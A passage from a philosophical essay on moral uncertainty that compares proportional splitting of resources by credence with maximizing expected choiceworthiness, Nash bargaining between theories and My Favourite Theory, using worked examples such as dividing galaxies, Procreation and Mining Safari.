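Lloyd shows why this matters with a risk-averse theory. In the galaxies case, suppose again that theory A's value is ten times the square root of the number of galaxies it gets, while B's value is still linear. A lottery then gives A's representative a 60% chance of 100 galaxies, which is worth 60 to her, the same as 36 galaxies for certain. She will therefore accept fewer than 60 galaxies to avoid the risk of getting none. The table shows how many she gets. Its first three rows use Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula.

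| If there is no deal | A's galaxies if both theories are linear | A's galaxies if A dislikes gambles |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery decides everything | 60 | about 50 |
| Every theory gets its worst outcome | 60 | about 43 |
| The civilization does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Each representative spends her own share | 60 | 60 |

The third row is zero because doing nothing leaves every galaxy wild. That is already the best outcome for B's representative, so she would refuse every deal.

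Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to gambles should reduce its share when nobody is gambling. That seems right, and it favours the last row over the first two. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a doubt about splitting that applies to the last row as well. If both theories are linear, a 60% chance of all 100 galaxies is as good on theory A as 60 galaxies for certain, and a 40% chance is as good on theory B as 40 galaxies for certain. Neither representative would mind if the civilization replaced the split with one toss of a weighted coin, so any reason to insist on the split must come from outside both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget would be equally happy to let a coin toss decide who gets all of it, though Lloyd isn't sure he shares their reaction.

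### Nets or wheels

Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim that their theory stops moral doubt from making life too demanding. In their example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks him to use the money to save a child's life instead. He is confident in common-sense morality, which permits him to buy the car, but he has some credence in Singer's view, on which buying it may be seriously wrong. Only donating is certain to be permissible, so George seems to have to donate. The same reasoning applies to the rest of his spare money if he has any non-trivial credence in Singer's view, even a low one.

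MacAskill and colleagues suggest counting George's own interests among his reasons. Leora Sung objects that this would sometimes forbid George to sacrifice his interests, when he only wanted to be allowed not to sacrifice them.

As in Plant's version, Singer's representative controls only her own share. If George has $5,000 and a 10% credence in Singer's view, she sends $500 to the foundation and has nothing to trade for the rest. The common-sense representative is indifferent between donating the money and buying the car. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that both options are appropriate in that case, so George may give everything or only $500.

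This stipulation creates a problem. If common-sense morality is indifferent, giving everything is a Pareto improvement, because it is better on Singer's view and worse on neither. Elsewhere in the article, Kaczmarek and colleagues require a bargain to make all such improvements. They could reply that common-sense morality gives some weight to George's own projects, and so slightly favours the car. But then its representative should spend her whole share on the car, and George would no longer be free to give everything.

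### When there is nothing to divide

A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a decision maker pushes a man with a heavy backpack into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. She can't divide the push in proportion to her credences. Even if she could save one of the strangers by dangling the man's legs over the track, Kaczmarek and colleagues think this would fully violate his rights.

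They offer two ways to extend their theory to such cases. In the first, each representative holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in the theory she represents, and the winner decides. The decision maker therefore has a 10% chance of pushing the man, and if she does, she kills him while 90% confident that it is a terrible wrong. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

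In the second version, the lottery stays imaginary and the decision maker does whatever would be most likely to win it, so she leaves the man alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this departure from their own model by arguing that people want a theory of moral uncertainty to give them a definite plan.

Sometimes the representatives would both prefer another option to a lottery. In another of the article's cases, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The decision maker is evenly split between Singer's view, on which each animal's life counts as 1, and a view of Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's counts as a quarter. A lottery over which shaft to block is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, while blocking neither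 is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives would agree in advance to leave the shafts open. Applying proportional splitting literally would mean dividing the bricks between the shafts, which would partly block both and kill every animal.

Lloyd uses lotteries to connect the two kinds of case. If a resource comes in indivisible units, he would hold a separate lottery for each one. With 100 galaxies, A would usually get between 50 and 70, and with a million star systems its share would be very close to 60%.

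Neither version does well in Gustafsson's case of the philosophical paper, where the decision maker reads a paper that raises her credence in one theory to 0.6 and then goes "up" or "down". Once she has read it, the representatives have nothing to trade, and the most likely winner is always "up". Always going up is worth 3.4 on each theory, while always going down is worth 4. A real lottery gives her 3.64 on each. The representatives could avoid the loss by signing a contract before she reads the paper, but Lloyd's version wouldn't hold them to it, because it relies on what they would have agreed given her present credences and evidence.

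### One decision or several

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, under which the donation choice matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing choice matters far more. The table gives the value of each combination of choices on each theory's own scale.

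| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers the choices together, the representatives would agree on the second row, which is an obvious compromise. If she considers them separately, each is a tie and the representatives have nothing to trade. Tossing a coin for each choice has an expected value of 0 on both theories. The version without a real lottery permits either option in a tie, so she may kill one person and fund the homeless, which has a value of −9 on both theories.

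Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. They think the only non-arbitrary model would include every decision Jenny will ever make, and nobody could use such a model. This was one reason they tentatively preferred a form of maximizing in 2019. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that by 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer considered bargaining clearly inferior.

Plant sees the problem as a reminder that planning is hard, even for people with no moral doubts. He imagines a student with 60% credence that poverty is the priority and 40% that extinction risk is. If she plans her career separately from her donations, she might spend 60% of it in international development and 40% in AI safety research, and probably succeed at neither. If she plans them together, she can specialise in one field and give more money to the other.

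Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more definite answer in their joint article. They call it decisionism, the view that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. On this view, Jenny should settle both questions at once, since she easily can, but nobody has to settle on a complete plan for the rest of their life, since that is impossible. They are only "cautiously optimistic" about decisionism because they haven't said exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something.

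Decisionism gives the right result for Jenny, but it makes the advice depend on how well people can plan. Suppose the civilization reaches its galaxies one at a time, can't divide any of them, and follows the version of decisionism that picks the most likely winner. A has a 60% chance of winning each galaxy, so all 100 go to A's use. If the civilization can decide about all 100 at once, it divides them 60–40. Two civilizations with the same credences and galaxies would therefore divide their galaxies differently because one is better at planning.

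### Why should a theory own anything?

Lloyd defends the idea of ownership by comparing moral doubt with scarcity. A society has too few resources to satisfy everyone, and property rights and trade deal with this elegantly. Similarly, someone in moral doubt feels pulled in several directions by different parts of herself, often because resources are limited. With unlimited money, Jane could fund every charity on both lists. A surgeon tempted to kill one patient for organs that would save five others would have no dilemma if she had organs to spare. Markets can also settle conflicts that don't involve scarce goods, as when one person pays another not to repeat gossip.

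The two problems have a similar structure, but the usual reasons for respecting property don't apply to moral theories. People need things of their own to live their lives, and taking those things wrongs them. A moral theory has no life to live, so if the civilization gives nothing to theory B, it may be making a terrible mistake, but it doesn't wrong B.

The comparison also doesn't explain why the shares should equal the credences. Trade can remove waste from almost any initial distribution, so the representatives could start with equal shares and still make every deal that benefits them both. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their theory "builds in" proportionality as the default response. The market therefore can't be an independent argument for proportionality.

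They could answer that we should judge the theory by its results, which include needing no exchange rate between theories and resisting fanaticism. Equal shares would also need no exchange rate, but they would give half of the galaxies to a theory with a credence of one in a million if it had only one rival. So the shares should depend on credences in some way, but many rules would meet that condition. For example, making each share proportional to the square of the credence would give A 69 galaxies and B 31.

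There is a good argument against dividing resources in proportion to squared credences. Suppose the civilization notices that A comes in two versions that recommend exactly the same thing, and has 30% credence in each. The squares are now 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so the two versions together get only 53 galaxies. The division shouldn't change, because nothing important has. If a theory's share depends only on the credence in it, matching shares to credences is the only way to avoid this problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same advantage. But this argument only concerns how to split resources once someone has decided to split them. A maximizer doesn't accept that a theory's share should depend only on its credence, because the stakes matter to her too.

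### Is the intuition a bias?

Most of the support for matching shares to credences therefore has to come from intuition. Kaczmarek and colleagues "gather" that many people share the intuition, but cite no survey. This makes it more important to settle Lloyd's worry that it is a bias, like savers' tendency to divide their money according to the mix of funds on offer.

Research on savers suggests that the habit is common. *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) reviews several studies of it. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 2001 that some people spread their retirement contributions evenly over the available funds, whatever the funds were. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang found in 2006 that savers tended to choose a few funds and divide their money evenly among them, though this tendency was weaker among those who used more funds. Guido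 Baltussen and Thierry Post found in 2011 that people discarded the unattractive assets and split their money equally among the rest, even when another allocation was better at every level of return. Daniel Fernandes found in 2013 that the bias was stronger in investors who relied more on intuitive judgment, which gives some reason to doubt a principle that rests on intuition.

However, someone with the savers' habit would divide the galaxies 50–50 even if her credence in A were 0.9. So the habit might explain why people want to split, but not why they want to match shares to credences by splitting 60–40.

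Lloyd cites a 1991 paper by Graham Loomes as a closer parallel. Lloyd reports that, in at least some experiments, many people who are unsure about facts divide their resources in proportion to the probabilities. This can look like a mistake. Suppose someone has 100 tokens to bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each token on the correct side pays $1. Putting every token on heads wins an average of $60, while a 60–40 division wins an average of $52, just as with the galaxies.

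Lloyd also argues that moral doubt differs from doubt about the coin. Someone who bets on the coin thousands of times is almost certain to do better by always backing heads. Nobody can repeat a bet on a moral theory like this, because a theory that is true in one choice is true in all of them. This removes one argument for backing the likelier theory, but it isn't an argument for matching. The long-run argument also doesn't apply to a single bet on the coin, and dividing the tokens 60–40 doesn't seem any wiser then.

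Simple rules can still work well when people can't trust their estimates. De Giorgi and Mahmoud mention evidence that equal division often outperforms more sophisticated investment strategies, partly because it doesn't depend on unreliable estimates of how assets move together. Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, split his own retirement contributions equally between bonds and stocks to minimize his regret. But this defence suits equal division better than matching, because matching relies on credences that people find hard to estimate.

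A study could test the intuition by describing Jane's options differently to two groups while keeping her credences the same for both. One group could read that the first theory recommends four deworming charities and the second a single soup kitchen, and the other that the first recommends a single deworming charity and the second four soup kitchens. If the first group gave much more to deworming than the second, the intuition would look like the savers' habit. If both groups gave 60% to deworming when Jane's credence in the first theory was 0.6 and 80% when it was 0.8, the intuition would at least be about credences, though perhaps still the kind of matching that Loomes found.

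## Does splitting leave every theory worse off?

A rule that gives every theory a share can still lead to a result that is worse, according to every theory, than another available one. So the fact that every theory gets something doesn't show that matching shares to credences is harmless, though someone might think so even without finding the rule intuitive. The lack of a common scale can't justify such a result, because seeing that it is worse doesn't require comparing value across theories.

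Dividing the hundred galaxies 60–40 passes this test, because no other division is better on both theories. But this case is unusually easy, because the galaxies are all alike, their uses don't interfere with each other, and the civilization doesn't expect to learn anything new about morality. Splitting can go wrong when any one of these conditions fails.

### Shares that cancel out

In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, Jane can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets, and she has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. If she matches those credences by splitting her money evenly between fertility treatment and contraception, the two donations interfere with each other, and she might as well have wasted the money. Malaria nets have some value on both theories but are the best option on neither, so proportional splitting never funds them.

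The imagined representatives of the two theories can't fix this by acting separately. On total utilitarianism, a given sum does 10 units of good if spent on fertility treatment and 3 if spent on nets. The utilitarian representative therefore does better by funding fertility treatment whatever the other representative does, and the anti-natalist likewise does better by funding contraception. Although each makes the best use of her own share, together they achieve nothing. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma.

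Even if Jane's credences are 99% and 1%, any split that funds both fertility treatment and contraception is worse on both theories than some other division. Suppose she moves 1% of her money from each of these causes to nets. The overall effect on births stays the same. Funding only nets would be worth 3 on both theories, so the extra 2% adds 0.06 on each.

Backing one theory doesn't have this flaw. If total utilitarianism is more probable, My Favourite Theory gives everything to fertility treatment, and no other use of the money is better according to total utilitarianism. A maximizer who treats the theories' numbers as being on the same scale funds nets when her credence in total utilitarianism is between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, she gives everything to the cause that is best according to the more probable theory.

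### Shares that combine badly

The shares do even worse in the flooded mineshafts case, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Mining Safari. The table gives each action's value on Singer's view and on Kagan's, with added entries for the coin toss and for the averages at equal credences.

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 | 10 |
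| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Toss a coin between those two | 15 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Partly block both shafts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks and tossing a coin both give each view a share, but according to each view, both are worse than leaving the shafts open.

The figures of 16 and 8 seem to be a slip for 18 and 9, since leaving the shafts open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Either pair beats the coin toss, but the difference changes what a maximizer does. On the printed figures, leaving the shafts open averages 12, so she blocks the canaries' shaft, which averages 12.5. On the corrected figures, leaving them open averages 13.5, so she agrees with the bargainers.

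Her answer also depends on the exchange rate between the two views. The table assumes that a giraffe has the same value on both. If a canary has the same value on both instead, the values in Kagan's column are four times as large. On the printed figures, she then blocks the giraffes' shaft, because that averages 25 and leaving both shafts open averages 24. On both views, leaving both shafts open is better than the coin toss at any exchange rate.

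Proportional splitting goes wrong in all these cases because it spends each share on some theory's first choice. It therefore gives nothing to an option that is second-best on every theory, however good it is.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a less exotic example of the same thing, although they use it for another purpose. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient creatures do. Cash transfers to poor communities are worth 10 on both views. A campaign for veganism is worth 20 if all sentient creatures matter and 0 if only humans do. Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans, but also harms some animals, is worth 15 and 9 respectively. If Abdullah thinks the two views are equally likely, he might split the money equally between cash transfers and the vegan campaign. Assuming half the money does half the good, this split is worth 15 if all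 sentient creatures matter and 5 if only humans do. Eradicating the disease is just as good if all sentient creatures matter, and better if only humans do.

### Letting the theories trade

Kaczmarek and colleagues' remedy is to let the representatives make a deal. Written out for two theories, the product of gains that they maximize is

(CW₁(x) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(x) − CW₂(d)).

Here *x* is the deal and *d* is the disagreement point.

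John Nash proposed this solution in 1950 and showed that it is the only one that meets four conditions. Rescaling either party's values doesn't change the deal. No other option is better for one party and worse for none. Parties in identical positions do equally well. And removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference. The last condition is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the suggestion that removing an unchosen option could matter if it was the best one party could have hoped for.

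The formula works without an exchange rate because it compares percentage changes. Suppose one deal gives two parties gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 6. The second deal halves the first party's gain and increases the other's by only half, so the product falls from 16 to 12.

The formula also shows why nets win in Procreation when Jane's credences are even. If *f*, *c* and *m* are again the proportions of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and nets, the product is

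(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)².

The first term is largest when all the money goes to nets, and the second does no harm when *f* and *c* are equal.

The answer changes if Jane has 60% credence in total utilitarianism. Without a deal, 60% of her money goes to fertility treatment and 40% to contraception, which is worth 2 on total utilitarianism and −2 on anti-natalism. Spending everything on nets would give the utilitarian representative a gain of 1 and the anti-natalist a gain of 5. The product of their gains is largest when about 12% goes to fertility treatment and 88% to nets, which gives them gains of about 1.8 and 3.4. The utilitarian wins this concession because she has less to lose if the talks fail.

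People who make such deals need a way to enforce them, because after the anti-natalist has paid for nets, the utilitarian would still do better by her own theory's standards if she spent her share on fertility treatment. Jane doesn't have this problem, because she is one person and can do what the representatives would have agreed to.

### Different galaxies and different years

Even when the uses don't interfere, trade can help if the resources aren't all alike. Suppose 50 of the 100 galaxies are unusually dense. Filling a dense galaxy with happy lives adds 3 points on theory A instead of 1, while leaving it wild still adds 1 point on theory B. Splitting each kind of galaxy 60–40 is worth 120 points on A and 40 on B. Filling all the dense galaxies and leaving all the ordinary ones wild is worth 150 on A and 50 on B.

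Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, makes a similar objection to funders who give each cause a fixed yearly budget. He measures the good done by one cause in "greens" and by the other in "reds", and compares grants of equal size. In the first year, the funder makes a grant worth 10 greens but turns down one worth 2 reds, so 10 greens must be better than 2 reds. It also makes a grant worth 3 reds but turns down one worth 5 greens, so 3 reds must be better than 5 greens. These choices imply that a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

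The next year is worse for greens and better for reds, but the budgets stay the same. Sempere gives no figures for that year, so suppose the funder makes a grant worth 3 greens and turns down one worth 4 reds. A green must now be worth more than 1.3 reds, which contradicts the previous year's choices. The funder also ends up with less of both than it could have had. Moving one grant's worth of money from reds to greens in the first year would have lost 3 reds and gained 5 greens. Making the opposite transfer in the second year would have lost 3 greens and gained 4 reds, for a total gain of 2 greens and 1 red.

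Sempere applies the same objection to a rule that picks a theory at random for each decision, with each theory's chance of being picked equal to one's credence in it. The rule may follow a theory when little is at stake according to that theory and ignore it when a great deal is.

A commenter on the forum version of Sempere's post replies that the yearly budgets cause the problem, not having several worldviews. A funder that cared only about greens would make the same mistake if it spent a fixed sum every year, turning down a grant worth 5 greens in the first year and making one worth 3 in the second. The solution is to let each worldview save and borrow. The green budget gains 2 greens by borrowing from its second year, and the red budget gains 1 red by saving for its second year. These are the same gains as from Sempere's transfer.

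This reply seems right for his example, but saving can't help with the dense galaxies because that problem isn't about timing. The representatives have to swap galaxies, or at least choose which ones make up their shares.

Trade and borrowing also create problems that the arithmetic doesn't include. Another commenter points out that animal welfare organizations could hardly survive if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. Borrowing also requires trust that the loan will be repaid. Alarm about AI might grow every year, so that the budget for a worldview focused on AI risks keeps borrowing from the budget for one focused on farm animals, with repayment always promised for when the alarm subsides. The farm animal worldview has its own budget partly as protection in case the AI worldview is badly wrong. Sempere admits that funders can't yet estimate the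 value of grants in different causes well enough to find all the available improvements, although he thinks a large foundation could afford to develop better estimates.

### When credences are about to shift

An agent who expects news about morality faces a problem that saving and borrowing can't solve. Gustafsson used such a case against My Favourite Theory. In his case, a new paper will raise the agent's credence in one of two theories from ½ to ½ + *e*. She can then go up, which is worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, or down, which is worth 4 on both. Neither Gustafsson nor Kaczmarek and colleagues test proportional splitting, so the calculations that follow are not theirs.

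Suppose she can divide her resources between going up and going down, and that a mixture is worth the weighted average of its parts. After reading the paper, she puts ½ + *e* of her resources into going up and ½ − *e* into going down.

Let *e* be 0.1 and suppose T1 is true. The paper has a 60% chance of supporting T1, in which case her division is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. It has a 40% chance of supporting T2, in which case her division is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. The expected value is therefore 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64, and by symmetry it is the same if T2 is true. Always going down would be worth 4 on both theories.

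For any *e*, splitting has an expected value on each theory of

(½ + e)(4.5 + e) + (½ − e)(2.5 − 3e) = 3.5 + e + 4e².

This is less than 4 whenever *e* is below ¼, which is also when My Favourite Theory fails. The table shows that splitting loses less, but it is still worse on both theories than always going down.

| Expected value on each theory | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.25 |
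|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Proportional splitting | 3.56 | 3.64 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Always going down | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Splitting does badly here even without a compromise option like going down. The civilization with even credences in A and B expects an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6, and it can only fill each galaxy or leave it wild. If it puts all 100 galaxies to the use that the argument supports, the expected value is 60 on each theory. If it splits them in proportion to its new credences, the supported theory gets 60 galaxies and the other gets 40, so the expected value on each theory is only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52.

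Here 52 and 60 are expected values on each theory separately, so comparing them doesn't require an exchange rate. It did when the civilization had already reached 60–40 credences, because the two numbers were then averages across the theories. For any *e* below ½, splitting has an expected value of 50 + 200e² on each theory, which is less than the 50 + 100e from giving everything to the theory the evidence favors.

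The representatives could avoid the loss by signing a contract, before the news arrives, that gives every galaxy to whichever theory the argument supports. The contract amounts to a bet that each representative expects to win, because she assumes her own theory is true when she calculates the odds.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a bet of this kind between people. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and an even split would be worth 20 to each. But if they agree in advance to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

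The representatives have to agree to the contract before the argument appears. Afterwards, the losing representative would want her 40 galaxies back, and Lloyd's version of bargaining would let her have them. Holding her to the contract requires a kind of resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that resolute people ignore new moral evidence, but this has less force here because the allocation of all the galaxies depends on that evidence. His objection that resolute choice privileges an earlier moment still applies.

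This objection does not apply in two cases. A civilization that expects no more evidence can split its galaxies 60–40 without following a plan that is worse than some alternative on both theories. And if both theories have logarithmic returns, splitting in proportion to the updated credences is exactly what an expected-value maximizer would do if the stakes were equal on both theories, so no other plan is better on both.

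### What every unbeaten plan has in common

Critch and Russell prove a general result that covers all these cases. They have in mind people, companies or states that share an agent, but the mathematics applies equally to moral theories. They assume the agent can choose between plans at random, so it can achieve any weighted average of two plans' expected results. The set of achievable results is then convex, which means that its edge has no dents when plotted on a graph with each theory's value on its own axis.

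Suppose any plan that is better than a given plan on one theory is worse on the other. The given plan's result must then lie on the outer edge of the set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives a weight for each theory, and the plan has the highest weighted sum of expected values of any available plan. Conversely, if a plan maximizes such a sum and both weights are positive, any plan that is better on one theory is worse on the other. If one weight is zero, a plan can maximize the sum even though a tied plan is better on the theory with zero weight. The same problem arose for My Favourite Theory when the favourite theory ranked two options equally.

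For the original galaxies, the achievable results form a straight line from 100 on A and 0 on B to 0 on A and 100 on B. Moving along this line improves the result on one theory only by worsening it on the other, so no alternative beats a single 60–40 split. A maximizer would be willing to choose that split only if a galaxy counted equally in either use after weighting by credences and stakes. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, this requires B's stakes to be 1.5 times A's. Every division then ties, so someone who splits 60–40 acts like a maximizer who accepts that exchange rate and happens to pick this division.

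If her credence in A rises to 0.7 and she splits 70–30, she acts as if B's stakes were 2.3 times A's. In general, this implied exchange rate is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is her credence in A, so it changes whenever her credences do. In the expected-argument case, the rate is 1.5 if the argument supports A and 0.67 if it supports B. Under any plan that splits the galaxies in both situations, both theories could gain from a trade. B's representative could give up a galaxy when the argument supports A and get one back when it supports B, and each theory would gain 0.2 galaxies in expectation. The splits of the dense and ordinary galaxies also imply different rates, as do Sempere's yearly budgets.

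A maximizer's weights also change when she learns something, but her plan stays consistent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the rule for an agent that serves two people with different beliefs. The agent should judge what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs, and shift priority towards whoever predicted its observations better. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an argument for A had a 0.6 probability of appearing if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. Once the argument appears, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, which are the new credences. Someone who updates her credences and keeps her exchange rate fixed therefore already follows this rule, which explains why Gustafsson found that any fixed rate passes his test.

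### Can bargaining supply the weights?

The result doesn't show which weights are right, or that they measure how much is at stake on each theory. Stefan Riedener has tried to use a related theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to ground exchange rates between theories. If a person's overall moral judgments satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and never favour an option that is worse on every theory, she judges as if she had such rates. Gustafsson replies that many sets of judgments meet these conditions, and that choosing between them seems arbitrary.

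A defender of bargaining can argue that if coherence requires only that some fixed weights exist, they could come from a deal rather than from a comparison of values. On the printed figures for Mining Safari, leaving the shafts open maximizes the weighted sum as long as Singer's view has between 25% and 43% of the weight. A bargainer with equal credence in the two views therefore acts as if a point on Kagan's view were worth between 1.3 and 3 points on Singer's, but she doesn't have to believe that it is.

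Sempere objects that negotiated rates are "dangling", because they depend on each side's bargaining position, skill and stubbornness. He thinks a funder would do better to reflect on how much it values one outcome relative to another, much as people estimate probabilities. Commenters answer that this assumes the funder has a single coherent set of values to discover, which someone in moral doubt lacks. Skill and stubbornness also don't affect the deal under the Nash formula, which depends only on the credences, the options and the disagreement point.

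But the rates still depend on which options are available, which causes trouble when there are several deals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash rule differs from every version of maximizing. When two causes tie, a maximizer considers every mixture of them equally good, whereas the Nash rule can strictly favour a mixture. Each Nash deal maximizes some weighted sum, but the weights can differ between deals. For example, if Jenny settles her choices about killing and about her donation separately by coin tosses, the result is worth 0 on both her theories, while one deal covering both choices is worth 9.

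The representatives can avoid such losses by settling everything in a single deal, but few people could plan that far ahead. They could also negotiate once and keep the resulting exchange rate for all later decisions. This would make the bargainer a maximizer from then on, and with linear theories she would almost never split again. If the civilization kept the rate of 1.5 implied by its first 60–40 division, and its credence in A then rose from 60% to 61%, it would put every later galaxy to A's use.

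## What counts as one theory, and can the shares be manipulated?

To follow the most probable theory or give each theory a share, people first have to decide what counts as one theory. The civilization is 60% confident in A and 40% confident in B, so under My Favourite Theory it uses all 100 galaxies as A recommends. Suppose it then notices that A comes in two versions. Both favour filling every galaxy with happy lives, but one permits breaking trivial promises and the other forbids it. The civilization finds the two versions equally plausible, so it now has 30% confidence in each version of A and 40% in B. B is now the most probable theory, so all 100 galaxies stay wild, even though the distinction between the two versions of A is irrelevant to how the galaxies should be used.

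A follower of My Favourite Theory needs a principle for deciding whether two moral views count as one theory or two. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of theory individuation.

### Counting finely

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two views count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This rule is definite, but it sometimes gives strange results. If dividing the galaxies is the last decision the civilization will ever make, the two versions of A will never prescribe different things, so they count as one theory and A wins. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone will later have to decide whether to break a trivial promise, they count as two and B wins.

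MacAskill objected that My Favourite Theory can also follow a theory that the agent is almost certain is false. In Lloyd's abstract version of the case, ninety-eight theories with 1% credence each agree that one option is best and another is worst, while a single theory with 2% credence ranks them the other way round. My Favourite Theory follows the single theory. In MacAskill's version, the many theories are forms of prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The agent is nearly certain that prioritarianism is true but doesn't know how much more such benefits matter, so their credence is split among its many forms. Utilitarianism isn't split in this way, so its 2% is more than any single form of prioritarianism has.

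Gustafsson replies that the objection must depend on one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. This is My Favourite Option, which leads to value pumps. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. But then some non-arbitrary principle must group them, and a follower of My Favourite Theory can adopt that principle.

A critic might assume only that a theory with a tiny credence shouldn't decide what to do. Gustafsson answers that this weaker assumption leads to the same cycles, though less often, just as requiring a large majority in an election makes voting paradoxes rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

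For example, suppose there are twenty possible uses for a galaxy, arranged in a circle, and twenty theories with about 5% credence each. Each theory ranks a different use first and the others in clockwise order after it. Moving one place anticlockwise is then better on nineteen theories, and worse only on the theory that ranks the current use first. Suppose someone follows her favourite theory unless at least 90% of her credence is against it. She makes nineteen of the twenty moves because they are better on her favourite theory, and the other because about 95% of her credence favours it. If each move uses up a few stars, she ends up back at the original use with fewer stars.

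Gustafsson's point about grouping is less convincing, because it leaves open what the right principle is. Utilitarianism is the limiting case of prioritarianism in which the extra weight for worse-off people shrinks to zero. A principle that grouped all versions of prioritarianism by similarity might therefore include utilitarianism too, and it isn't obvious where else to set the boundary.

He also suggests that a bias against theories with arbitrary details "may be founded", since arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory. But the agent could already have accounted for that defect when she gave prioritarianism 98% of her credence. If so, she would count the defect twice if she ignored prioritarianism because no single version reaches 2%.

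### Grouping theories that can be compared

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) shows that the problem arises in ordinary cases. In one example, someone is 99% confident in some form of commonsense morality and 1% confident in classical utilitarianism. She doesn't know exactly how wrong it is to break a promise, or whether her duties to her children are twice or five times as strong as her duties to strangers. Each combination of answers is a separate theory, and she has less than 1% credence in each. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, she should therefore always do what utilitarianism recommends.

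Tarsney's coarse-grained variant of My Favourite Theory, which follows the most credible group of comparable theories, might avoid this. The versions of commonsense morality agree about many cases, which may give them a common scale, and together they could have up to 99% of her credence. But if the versions can't be compared, each forms its own group, and utilitarianism is again the most credible group.

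Counting groups instead of theories raises a similar problem, because a small change in credence can change the groups. Tarsney argues that a theory that values two things can make it possible to compare theories that each value only one of them. Suppose the civilization has 35% credence in A, which values only happy lives, 25% in B, which values only wilderness, and 40% in C, which can't be compared with either. It follows C. Then someone proposes D, which values both happy lives and wilderness at a definite rate of exchange, and the civilization moves one percentage point of credence from A to D. If D makes A and B comparable, A, B and D form a group with 60% of the credence, and C loses every galaxy.

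Larger groups have another problem. Tarsney considers someone with 99.9% credence in a theory that derives morality from mutually beneficial agreements and 0.1% in Kantianism, which seems to give its own reasons absolute priority over reasons of that kind. If the two theories are comparable on those terms, the person should follow Kantianism whenever they conflict. Tarsney is willing to accept this "up to a point", and hopes that a general solution to the problem of tiny probabilities will make it less serious.

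### What subdivision does to shares

Proportional splitting avoids the original problem, because A's two versions still get 60 galaxies between them. This holds even if the versions favour slightly different kinds of happy lives, because how they use A's 60% doesn't affect B. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also avoids the problem, as long as both versions use A's original scale, since 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

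Equal shares fail. With two theories on the list, each gets 50 galaxies, but with three entries, A's two versions get 67 between them. This resembles the savers who put more money into bonds when their employer offered more bond funds. (Shares based on the number of a theory's adherents have a similar weakness if people can be copied.)

Credence-weighted minimax regret also fails, though less obviously. It gave a 60–40 division by setting 0.6 × (100 − *a*) equal to 0.4*a*. Once A is divided into two versions, each has a weighted regret of only 0.3 × (100 − *a*), which equals 0.4*a* when *a* is about 43, so A's share falls from 60 to about 43.

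The table shows how the galaxies are divided between A's use and B's use when all versions of A recommend the same thing, the stakes are equal, and every version counts as a separate theory.

| Rule | A is one theory | A has two versions | A has ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
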